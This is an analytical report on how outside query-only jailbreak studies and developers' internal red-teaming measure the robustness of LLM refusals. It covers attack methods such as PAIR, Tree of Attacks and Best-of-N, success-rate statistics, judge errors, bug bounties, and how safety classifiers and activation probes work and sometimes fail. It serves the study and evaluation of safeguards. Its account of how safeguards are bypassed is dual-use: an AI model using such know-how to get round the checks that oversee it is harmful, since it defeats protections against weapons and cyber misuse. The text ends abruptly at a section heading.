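# Query-only jailbreak research and internal red-teaming as evidence about AI refusals

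## What outside testers and developers can each observe

Companies that sell access to large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to keep those models from helping with certain dangerous tasks, such as making biological weapons or attacking computer networks. They train each model to refuse such requests, and the larger companies also use automated checks and have staff review suspicious accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to prevent. Refusal robustness is how well a deployed system keeps refusing harmful requests when someone tries to bypass its refusals.

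Academics, security firms and some public bodies usually test how robust a commercial model's refusals are by sending prompts and reading replies, as a customer would. Developers rely on internal red-teaming, which is adversarial testing that they run or commission before or after release, with their own data at hand. An outside group may publish a jailbreak of a system whose developer has just reported a long round of testing without a serious breach. Both findings may be right, even though they seem to conflict, because the two groups tested different claims and could see different things.

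### Kinds of jailbreak and kinds of access

A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biological weapons. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else. The meaning of "most" varies, even within a single paper. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is an account by Anthropic staff of the checks around the company's Claude models. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions in a domain, but its abstract sets the bar at detailed answers to all eight questions on a list. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which gets through a request that is very unlikely to do harm and is blocked only as a precaution.

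People also disagree about which safeguard an attacker has to beat for the result to count as a jailbreak. After a researcher posted a claimed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, a company spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the researcher had only got past the model's own conversational refusals. The spokesperson said the separate checks against the gravest risks were still running, so the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the safety systems. Someone who counts any harmful reply as a success will report more jailbreaks than someone who accepts Anthropic's standard.

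*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument in its title and supplies the usual terms for kinds of access. With query-only access, also called black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets the tester inspect or use the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), its activations (the numbers it computes while handling a particular input) and its gradients (calculations of how a small change would alter the output). Outside-the-box access covers documents, training data, code and internal test results rather than the model itself. Someone may have the full weights and know nothing about the training data, or the reverse. A developer has all three kinds of access, as well as its customers' traffic.

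### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks a commercial model for help breaking into a company's network. The stages below come from what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their own systems. Other companies' systems may work differently.

The developer knows something about the account before the request arrives. OpenAI allows some cybersecurity uses only for customers it has reviewed, and according to its *Cybersecurity checks*, each approval covers only a particular person or service, project, model and product. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI warned that a high volume of risky requests could trigger temporary extra checks on all later requests from the same account, whatever their subject, and that activity in its coding tool Codex could affect ChatGPT.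 The customer sees at most a delay, a notice or a missing reply. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, the notice does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation.

An outside tester who sends several hundred harmful prompts from one account may well be changing the system during the test. Two groups with identical prompts but different account histories could get different results, and neither could tell why from the replies. The developer can look up how it had rated each account.

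Next the request goes through a safety classifier, a separate automated check used to block requests or replies rated as harmful. The classifier only produces a score, so someone has to choose a threshold and decide what happens above it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open-weight classifier, leaves that choice to whoever deploys it. They may block the prompt, pass it to a larger model, ask the user to clarify, log it or send it to a person. A consumer chatbot and a research environment can therefore treat the same score differently. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests it believes are benign. It calls this band the safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

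Paying users see very little of how classifiers rate their requests. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a classifier block as a normal response with a refusal label, usually accompanied by a policy area such as "cyber" or "bio" and a short explanation. The documented fields contain no score, so a customer cannot tell whether a request barely crossed the threshold or was scored as plainly dangerous. OpenAI sorts requests into risk levels, and customers learn of a high rating through an error message or, after repeated cases, a warning email.

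Testers can also attribute a reply to the wrong model if they don't check which one produced it. Customers can ask Anthropic to send a blocked request to another model automatically, and for about an hour afterwards the service may send the rest of that conversation directly to that model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes similar rerouting. Both companies show which model replied.

If the request gets through, the model may still decline because of its training, in which case the refusal is ordinary text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes this from the labelled classifier block and from the error codes that malformed inputs produce, so an Anthropic customer can usually tell whether a classifier or the model stopped the request. Casper and colleagues complained in 2024 that testers with only query access cannot study input and output filters separately from the rest of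 the system. The label somewhat weakens that complaint because testers can see which layer acted, but they still can't see what the other layers would have done. When a classifier blocks a request before the reply begins, outsiders don't find out whether the model would have refused anyway.

The developer can measure how much the surrounding safeguards hold back, because it can run the model without them. In the tests that Cunningham and colleagues ran, a reply counted as harmful if it met at least half as many points on a marking scheme as a reply from the unprotected model. The developer can also monitor the model's internal computations for unsafe behaviour, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review for governments, lists as one of the places to watch. Both companies do this. Cunningham and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, that score activations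 as the model writes, and OpenAI has added activation classifiers of its own. An outside judge, the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as harmful, can assess the text obtained but can't compare it with a reply from the unprotected model to measure how much the safeguards held back.

The next check is on the reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the earlier design on which Cunningham and colleagues built, separate classifiers screened the prompt and the output. Both were trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about harmful and permissible content. The newer system scores the reply together with the request that prompted it. A lightweight check runs on all traffic, and a second check that uses more compute runs on whatever the first one flags. The customer may see a reply break off partway with a refusal label, or wait while OpenAI holds the text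 back until a check has finished. If the first check flags an exchange and the second clears it, the customer sees a normal answer. The developer can record both scores and compare them with the training examples. It can also measure how often the system would flag real traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues did with a shadow deployment, a trial in which the classifiers score live conversations without acting on them.

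A reply that breaks off partway is also hard to score. In one analysis of stored jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier fired at any point during the reply, and they noted that this might understate the attacker's success. An outside tester who received the first half of a useful answer might well count the attack as successful.

In the last stage, after the conversation has ended, both companies search their logs for patterns of misuse. This requires them to retain data, and the blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Fable 5 must accept 30 days of retention. OpenAI adds checks on individual requests for organisations whose data it has agreed not to keep. The customer sees only the consequences, such as a warning, a suspended user or the loss of access for a whole organisation, and can appeal. A tester who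 obtains a harmful reply on Monday and loses the account on Thursday will probably record a jailbreak, while the developer may say that its defences worked late. Which description is better depends on whether the reply was enough to do damage.

### Why a success and a failure weigh differently

If a developer claims that no input can get its system to help with a given kind of attack, one verified jailbreak refutes that claim, regardless of who found it or how little they knew about the system. A customer's transcript can provide this evidence just as well as the developer's internal records.

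A null result, a test in which no attack succeeded, shows only that the inputs tried did not work. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, as Casper and colleagues point out, so testers pick those that look promising and may miss one that would have worked. A run of failures does suggest that people with the testers' skill and time can't easily get past the safeguard, because otherwise one of them would probably have done so. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tries and on how closely the testers resemble the attackers one is worried about. A hundred failures by novices are poor evidence about specialists, and failures against last month's classifier may not carry over to this month's.

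Anthropic writes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, and that it expects people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. It claims that serious jailbreaks take a lot of effort to produce, that most are narrow, and that other layers of defense limit the damage. One narrow jailbreak doesn't contradict these claims. To dispute them, an outsider has to show that jailbreaks work broadly, take little effort or cause real harm, which requires much more than one transcript. A single technique would refute a claim that no universal jailbreak exists, but the tester would have to try it on a whole set of requests to show that it is universal.

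Developers who fail to find a jailbreak also can't conclude that none exists. White-box access lets testers use gradients to search for weak points, so a failed search with it is better evidence than a failed search by queries, but it still covers only some of the possible inputs.

### Five questions about comparable evidence

Whether outside and internal tests yield comparable evidence is really at least five questions, and access matters to each in a different degree.

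Finding a failure takes the least access. Queries are enough if the judge can tell whether the reply would help someone do harm, which can take an expert in fields like biology or computer security. White-box access makes the search faster.

Estimating how often failures happen is harder, because this can mean either the attack success rate or how often real users get harmful help. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtained a reply scored as harmful within a stated number of tries, called the query budget. Outsiders can measure it for prompts they chose themselves. Only the developer has the traffic needed to estimate how often real users get harmful help; OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions tests on difficult requests drawn from production use. Even the developer's estimate is probably too low, because harmful conversations that no classifier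 flagged go unnoticed in the logs until someone reads them.

Testing alone cannot rule out failures. The developer can narrow the range of possible failures further than an outsider can, by attacking each layer of the system separately and with stronger tools. When its tests find no failures, that result deserves more weight to the extent that the developer actually tested this way and reported how.

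Explaining a failure requires seeing inside the system. Suppose a harmful request got past a classifier. If its score fell just short of the threshold, a lower threshold would have stopped it but would also have blocked more innocent requests. If the score was close to zero, the training examples probably contained nothing like the request, and moving the threshold would hardly help. An outside tester can't tell these two cases apart. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that auditors with outside-the-box access can trace problems to datasets and to decisions about method.

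Predicting whether a fix will keep working depends partly on that explanation. OpenAI runs regression tests, which replay jailbreaks from earlier rounds against the new system. A pass shows that the old attacks no longer work, but it is weaker evidence about variations on them. Cunningham and colleagues observe that adversaries typically develop new attacks against previously effective defences. An outsider can try variations once the fix is live, but the developer can try them beforehand and see whether the scores changed for the whole family of attacks or only for the reported example.

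### The separate question of trust

None of this settles whether outside jailbreak results changed how far policymakers trust developers' safety claims. Policymakers' reactions need not match the technical merit of the results, since a ministry could be alarmed by a modest finding or never read a careful one. Policymakers do have reason to look beyond developers' own accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses as limited, and it adds that developers vary widely in how much they share. But a government that cites a jailbreak study may be using it to illustrate a view it already held. Better evidence of a change in trust would be a decision that officials tied to an outside result, such as a new demand for independent testing or a refusal to accept a developer's assurance that they had accepted before.

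## Academic attacks through public interfaces: what the success rates measure

In 2023 and 2024, several research groups automated the search for jailbreaks. Their programs sent harmful requests to a model in many wordings and stopped when a reply looked harmful or the query budget ran out. The programs needed only query access, so the same one could attack OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini and produce an attack success rate for each.

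*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, a method in which one language model revises the prompts aimed at another. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR by following several lines of revision at once and dropping weak ones. In *All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024), the target model reworded the requests itself. The attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) sent random variations of each request until one worked. It needed only query access, but three of the paper's ten authors worked at Anthropic, so it was only partly outside research.

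| Work | Affiliations | Models attacked | Requests | Query budget per request | Judge | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues (PAIR) | University of Pennsylvania | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Instant 1.2, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro, Llama 2, Vicuna | 100 | 90 | Llama Guard, a safety classifier | GPT-4 48%, Gemini Pro 73%, Claude 2.1 0% |
| Mehrotra and colleagues (Tree of Attacks) | Yale, Robust Intelligence, Google Research | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, PaLM 2, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2, Vicuna | 50 | 400 | GPT-4, with a separate check by the authors | GPT-4 90%, GPT-4o 94%, Claude 3 Opus 60% |
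| Takemoto | Kyushu Institute of Technology | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro | 390 | 25 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 81%, GPT-4 85%, Gemini Pro 83% |
| Hughes and colleagues (Best-of-N) | Speechmatics, MATS, University College London, Stanford, Oxford, Tangentic, Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, Llama 3 8B, two hardened versions of Llama 3 | 159 | 10,000 | GPT-4o, with manual review of every reply it flagged | GPT-4o 89%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50% |

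Takemoto's GPT-4 percentages for individual categories are all multiples of ten, which suggests that GPT-4 got 130 questions rather than the full 390.

The table shows what was possible against the systems of 2023 and 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several generations of models, including the GPT-5.6 models and Claude Fable 5, and added the classifiers described above, so the table is poor evidence about what a customer could get from a current system. The results for Llama and Vicuna still apply to those models, because anyone can download their weights and a downloaded copy doesn't change.

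The query counts also need care, because some averages leave out failed attacks. According to the abstract of the PAIR paper, the attack often needs fewer than twenty queries. The averages by model range from 10 for Vicuna to 56 for Llama 2, with about 24 for GPT-4, but they cover only the requests on which PAIR succeeded. On GPT-4 it failed on 52 of the 100 requests and used all 90 queries each time, so the average over all requests is about 58. Takemoto's figure of about five iterations also excludes failures. Mehrotra and colleagues included the queries used in failed attacks, reasoning that someone attacking a fresh set of requests would have to make those queries too.

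### How the query budget drives the rate

Suppose each try has a 0.02% chance, or one in 5,000, of getting a harmful reply, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in N tries is then 1 − 0.9998^N, which is about 2% for 100 tries, 18% for 1,000 and 86% for 10,000. The model is as likely to refuse on the last try as on the first, so a reported success rate of 0.02% per try and one of 86% over 10,000 tries could both describe it correctly.

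Real attacks don't follow this formula. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Hughes and colleagues succeeded on 41% of requests with 100 tries per request and on 78% with 10,000. If every request had the same chance per try, the 41% would imply a chance of about 0.5%, and nearly every request would have succeeded long before 10,000 tries. Evidently some requests succeed quickly and others almost never do, so an average chance per try can't be used to predict the success rate with many more tries.

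Hughes and colleagues found that a different curve fits better: −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), where ASR is the attack success rate, N is the number of tries, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. For the two Claude figures, the left-hand side falls from 0.89 to 0.25, a reduction by a factor of about 3.6 for a hundred times as many tries. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, though the predictions were too low for the models with the highest eventual success rates. An outsider with a modest budget can therefore roughly estimate how often a richer attacker would succeed, provided the company doesn't intervene first.

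Attempts also depend on one another in other ways. PAIR and Tree of Attacks base each new prompt on earlier replies, which may raise the chance of success as an attack goes on. The account-level checks described earlier have the opposite effect.

Differences in the number of attempts allowed can also make comparisons between attacks misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each measures its quantity accurately. In a published comparison they cite, one attack scored 89% and another 31% on the same Llama 2 model. The first was allowed 392 replies per request, while the second was scored on a single final reply. If each try had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries would succeed about 98% of the time, so the method of counting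 could account for the whole gap.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each with no jailbreak, at a setting that makes replies unusually random. They got at least one reply scored as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published attacks had reached 88% on that model with a somewhat different judge. This suggests that some elaborate attacks add little to plain repetition. But with 500 tries, Best-of-N's success rate on three commercial models was between 3.5 and 22 times that of repeating the unmodified request.

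### What the judge counts as harmful

With 159 requests and up to 10,000 tries for each, a single test can produce more than a million replies, so researchers use automated judges. The crudest judges look for stock refusal phrases and count any reply without them as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared this method with stricter judges on eight attacks, 50 requests and three small open-weight models. An attack that used little-spoken languages scored 96.0% by phrase matching but 2.7% when another language model graded how specific and convincing the replies were. Of the 50 replies they inspected from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

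The same change of judge cut PAIR's success rate from 88–96% to 8–34%, depending on the model. The rate for a version of Takemoto's method fell from 100% to 4% on one of the three models. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the stricter judge against independent human labels, so its figures may be too low, and small models may not behave like commercial ones. But the lower rates are consistent with *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which reports that existing judges significantly overstated success compared with human judgments. The paper's explanation is that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, so a reply may comply with the request and still be useless.

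None of the four studies in the table relied on phrase matching, but better judges also give different results. Chao and colleagues tested six judges on 100 replies labelled by three expert annotators. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless replies and missed 7% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 7% and missed 47%. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they thought it more important to avoid calling a harmless reply a jailbreak than to avoid missing a harmful one.

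Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors when each request gets one try:

measured rate = (share of harmful replies caught × true rate) + (share of harmless replies wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

If the true success rate is 50%, a judge with GPT-4's error rates would produce a measured rate of 54.5% on average, and one with Llama Guard's would produce 30% from the same replies.

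Judges also make more mistakes on some kinds of reply than on others. Llama Guard flagged none of the replies to PAIR's roughly 9,000 attempts on Claude 2.1, although it had wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless replies in the earlier test. It probably makes its mistakes on borderline replies and seldom on plain refusals. Chouldechova and colleagues cite another study in which the judges often misclassified a safe kind of reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely did so with other models. Two equally safe models can therefore get different scores because of how they phrase their replies.

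Manual review helps catch false alarms, which matter more as the number of tries grows because one mistaken flag is enough to count the request as a success. Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged reply by hand, but used a generous standard that counted any reply containing relevant information, even if incomplete. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that StrongREJECT's automated judge, which assesses refusal and answer quality separately, did consistently well on both of the paper's datasets.

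### What the requests ask for

A success rate also depends on whether a model should refuse the requests. Takemoto used questions in 13 categories drawn from OpenAI's usage policy. Some concern malware or fraud, but others ask which stocks to buy or how to manage a suspected bowel disease. With no jailbreak and 25 tries, GPT-3.5 answered 34% of the questions, GPT-4 47% and Gemini Pro 56%. Each model answered nearly all the questions about political lobbying. The illegal activity category is more informative, because GPT-3.5 answered none of those questions without a jailbreak and 60% with one.

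Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in a different set of 160 requests. Of the ten on political activities, they judged that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A high success rate on such requests may show only that the researchers read the policy more strictly than the company does.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, removed several of these differences. They ran 19 attacks on six models with the same 100 requests and the same judge, and gave similar attacks the same budget. With 80 queries per request, Tree of Attacks succeeded on 36% of requests to GPT-4o and 17% of requests to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. Mehrotra and colleagues had reported 94% for GPT-4o. The two studies used different budgets, requests and judges, and GPT-4o itself may have changed, so nobody can say how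 much each contributed to the drop.

Luo and Han also sent the plain requests at every query limit. On GPT-4o these succeeded 7% of the time with five tries and 11% with 80, and on Claude Sonnet 4 the rate rose from 5% to 9%. On Vicuna it rose from 58% to 98%, compared with 75% for Tree of Attacks with the same 80 queries. An attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for sending the plain request as many times.

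### What outsiders cannot hold fixed

An academic can choose the requests, the judge and the budget, but the company controls the system under test and can change it without notice. OpenAI has at times offered dated snapshots, which are fixed versions of a model. Takemoto used three snapshots of GPT-3.5 from 2023 to measure the effect of updates. Manually written jailbreak prompts shared online succeeded on 77% of questions with the March snapshot, 66% with the June snapshot and 51% with the November snapshot. Takemoto's own method stayed above 80% on all three. Without dated snapshots, a tester who saw the success rate of the manually written prompts fall could not have told whether the model had changed or the test was faulty.

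Success rates can differ widely even when the attack, model version and requests are the same. Mehrotra and colleagues and Takemoto both ran PAIR against the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo with the same 50 requests. Mehrotra and colleagues got 44% with an average of 47 tries, while Takemoto got 88% with a limit of 25. The two studies used different judges and different models to write the prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues' PAIR results also differed from those of its inventors, and they could only list possible causes, such as chance and changes in the target or the judge over time.

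Success rates also vary with the system prompt, a set of instructions that a company or app maker puts ahead of the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. When Takemoto added a safety reminder to the instructions around each request, the success rate of handwritten jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 fell from 51% to 36%, while PAIR's fell only from 73% to 67%. A result obtained through a developer's programming interface may therefore not hold in its chat app.

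Success rates also depend on which filters are running. Hughes and colleagues switched off an optional safety filter in Gemini, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. Mehrotra and colleagues added Llama Guard as a check on replies. PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo then fell from 44% to 22%, while that of Tree of Attacks fell only from 84% to 80%. A low success rate may therefore come from a filter that happens to stop one attack but not another.

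Testers can also lose their accounts partway through a study. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies had suspended researchers without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. The risk of suspension can distort the published evidence too. According to the paper, some researchers choose milder topics to avoid trouble, and some share their findings only with close contacts.

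### The proposal for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments for the companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would protect researchers from legal action over good-faith safety research, provided they followed its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for such work. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, companies could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, or offer a transparent way to contest a suspension.

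Companies already ran access programmes for selected researchers, but Longpre and colleagues objected that these let a company favour people who share its outlook or know its staff. The US Department of Justice had said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but that does not stop a company from suing them or closing their accounts. The proposal's account of the obstacles comes largely from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, so it is good evidence that the problem existed but weak evidence of how common it was.

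Later arrangements, such as appeals and OpenAI's approvals for cybersecurity work, provide some of the protection that Longpre and colleagues wanted. But OpenAI still decides whom to approve, and they wanted to protect researchers whom the company had not chosen. A safe harbour would not by itself give outsiders a stable system to test, so they also listed continued access to an unchanging model among researchers' needs.

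### What the papers establish on the five questions

The papers establish that failures existed, especially since Hughes and colleagues read the replies behind their reported successes. It is less certain that the replies would have helped anyone do damage. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, a judge's score measures a reply against a stated criterion, not its capacity to facilitate harm.

Each paper reports an attack success rate for one combination of requests, budget, judge and model version. Readers can use the rate to compare attacks or models only where the other conditions match. It is easy to misread when it appears without those conditions in a government report or a law. A high rate across many separately written prompts also doesn't show that a universal jailbreak exists. Showing that requires a search of the kind in FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison of four models.

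The papers are least useful for showing that a model will reliably refuse. PAIR and Tree of Attacks each succeeded on only 4% of requests to Llama 2, which could have been mistaken for robustness. Luo and Han later tested two other attacks on a Llama 2 model, with 36 tries per request, and these succeeded on 97% and 100% of requests.

Explanations for these success rates remain tentative and rest only on the models' observed behaviour. Takemoto's success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 81% to 65% when a different model reworded the prompts, which fits the idea that a model can produce wordings that its own safeguards miss. Hughes and colleagues attribute their results mainly to the randomness they added, and found that a prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time.

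Outsiders can get some evidence of whether a fix will last by repeating tests over time. Fixes for well-known handwritten jailbreak prompts seem to hold. In Luo and Han's tests, three of these prompts succeeded on at most 1% of requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, a lower rate than plain requests achieved. Methods that write new prompts for each model have lasted longer, as Takemoto's three snapshots suggest, and Tree of Attacks still worked on about a sixth of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

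## Anthropic's safety classifiers: what a developer can measure from inside

When Anthropic tests its own safeguards, it controls the system as well as the requests, the judge and the query budget, and it can examine how the safeguards work internally. Two papers show how it has used this advantage to study safeguards built to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, described the first version in January 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues described its successor a year later.

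Collecting some of the evidence in these papers required access to Anthropic's own models, logs and training data. But the best-known claim, that nobody found a universal jailbreak, is based on tests by outsiders whom Anthropic paid to send prompts and read replies.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic generates training examples from a set of written rules it calls a constitution. The rules name topics to block, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and topics to allow, such as school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes questions on each topic, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes accidental refusals. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless text and trains a Claude model on all of this to predict whether a conversation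 is harmful.

Including the rules about permitted topics improved robustness by over 40% in one of Sharma and colleagues' experiments. Without these rules, a classifier needs a higher threshold to avoid blocking students, so it lets more attacks through. If testers find a gap, Anthropic can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without collecting harmful conversations by hand.

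Anthropic gave up the separate prompt and reply classifiers of 2025 after further testing showed that attackers could exploit the separation, because the reply classifier never saw the prompt. A single classifier that reads both cost 50% more to run, which is why the newer system starts with a cheaper check. In the final version that check is a probe, which makes this calculation at each point in the reply:

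p = σ(w·a + b)

Here p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned in training, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. By the paper's estimate for an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion. The system averages scores over neighbouring tokens because one stray high score could otherwise cut off a harmless reply.

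Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. It did almost as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two combined did better than either alone, apparently because they made different mistakes. The combined result calls for some caution because the researchers chose the best mix of the two scores on the same exchanges they used to report it, although an equal mix did nearly as well. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its output, but these exchanges probably can't test that, since the red-teamers presumably wrote their attacks against earlier systems without a probe.

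### Paid outsiders with query access

For the 2025 test, Anthropic recruited participants through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and counted 183 as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about weapons. An answer counted only if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's reply.

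Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The abstract's figure of "over 3,000" hours reflects the low end of that range. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions that met the required standard, though nine contained such answers to more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unprotected model's answers, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all their reports.

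The participants could query the system but not look inside it. They knew more than a customer would, because Anthropic described the system's architecture, told them which answers had passed and usually let them resubmit once. In later bounties it also supplied practice questions with marking schemes and raised the top reward to $35,000. Neither paper's main null result comes from a white-box search, although Anthropic had the weights of both the model and the classifiers. A well-funded outside group with the same recruits could have produced about as strong a null result. Anthropic's inside access helped it mainly to score and explain what the participants found.

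One report seemed to contain answers to all ten questions, but Anthropic traced the success to a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. Anthropic concluded that the classifier had worked and did not count the report as a universal jailbreak. No outsider could have made that diagnosis, but an attacker who receives the text doesn't care which component failed. Cunningham and colleagues later concluded that bugs in the surrounding software can create effective jailbreaks.

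Participants also exploited the judge. Many high-scoring answers covered points on the marking scheme without, in Sharma and colleagues' view, being much use. Because this error made the prize easier to win, it somewhat strengthens the null result. A more serious weakness is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the result applies to a system few people would have wanted to use.

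Anthropic then opened a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, and it paid the four a total of $55,000. The challenge used different questions from the bounty and probably a less strict classifier, so it is unclear whether the safeguard had become weaker or the attackers had improved.

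### What the 2026 bounties can support

Cunningham and colleagues ran bounties on four designs. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions to the half-marks standard. The table also shows how many attacks got answers to all eight.

| Design | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Answered all eight | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
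|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final design almost certainly adds much less computation than the improved system of 2025. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

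The evidence on robustness is weaker. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one high-risk vulnerability, the lowest rate of the four designs at 0.005 per thousand queries. If this design were no better than the last generation, we would expect 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. We would find no attack that answered all eight questions about 32% of the time. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because these calculations treat queries as independent. The final design is likely more robust than the last generation, but we can't tell from these counts whether it is more robust than the two designs in between.

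Conditions also changed between bounties. The designs guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the two-stage systems.

The paper's footnote on the two-stage design without a probe is perhaps its most useful evidence on how to read a null result. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak of that design in 569,000 queries, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether testing found a universal jailbreak therefore depended on who was attacking.

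Total hours can also make an attack sound harder than it is, because they include everyone's failed attempts. A skilled attacker only has to spend the hours their own attack takes. The four attacks that got answers to every question on the last-generation system took their finders 27 hours each on average, by their own reports.

### Why Anthropic looks for universal jailbreaks

The blogger Simon Willison objected in February 2025 that a jailbreak which answered only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. His objection is strengthened by Anthropic's later rewards, which paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Participants therefore had less reason to look for narrow jailbreaks, so a low count of them is weak evidence that few exist. The distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks still mattered in June 2026, when Anthropic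 described the jailbreak behind a US government order as potentially narrow (Willison, 2026).

Anthropic's reason for the distinction is that making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. A step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on the best participant's results, they assume that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest. The chance of success per step is then

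0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, an attacker with an unprotected model would succeed (0.95/0.77)^50, or about 36,000, times as often as one with a protected model. The paper's simulation gives a median of about 100,000. Over five steps, the same assumptions give a factor of less than three. Nearly all of the apparent protection comes from assuming that there are 50 steps and that someone who fails at one can't ask again. Sharma and colleagues call their mathematical model illustrative, and it supports their general point that partial answers are less useful in a long process. It doesn't show that narrow jailbreaks are harmless when an attacker lacks only one or two pieces of information.

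### Measurements that needed Anthropic's own data

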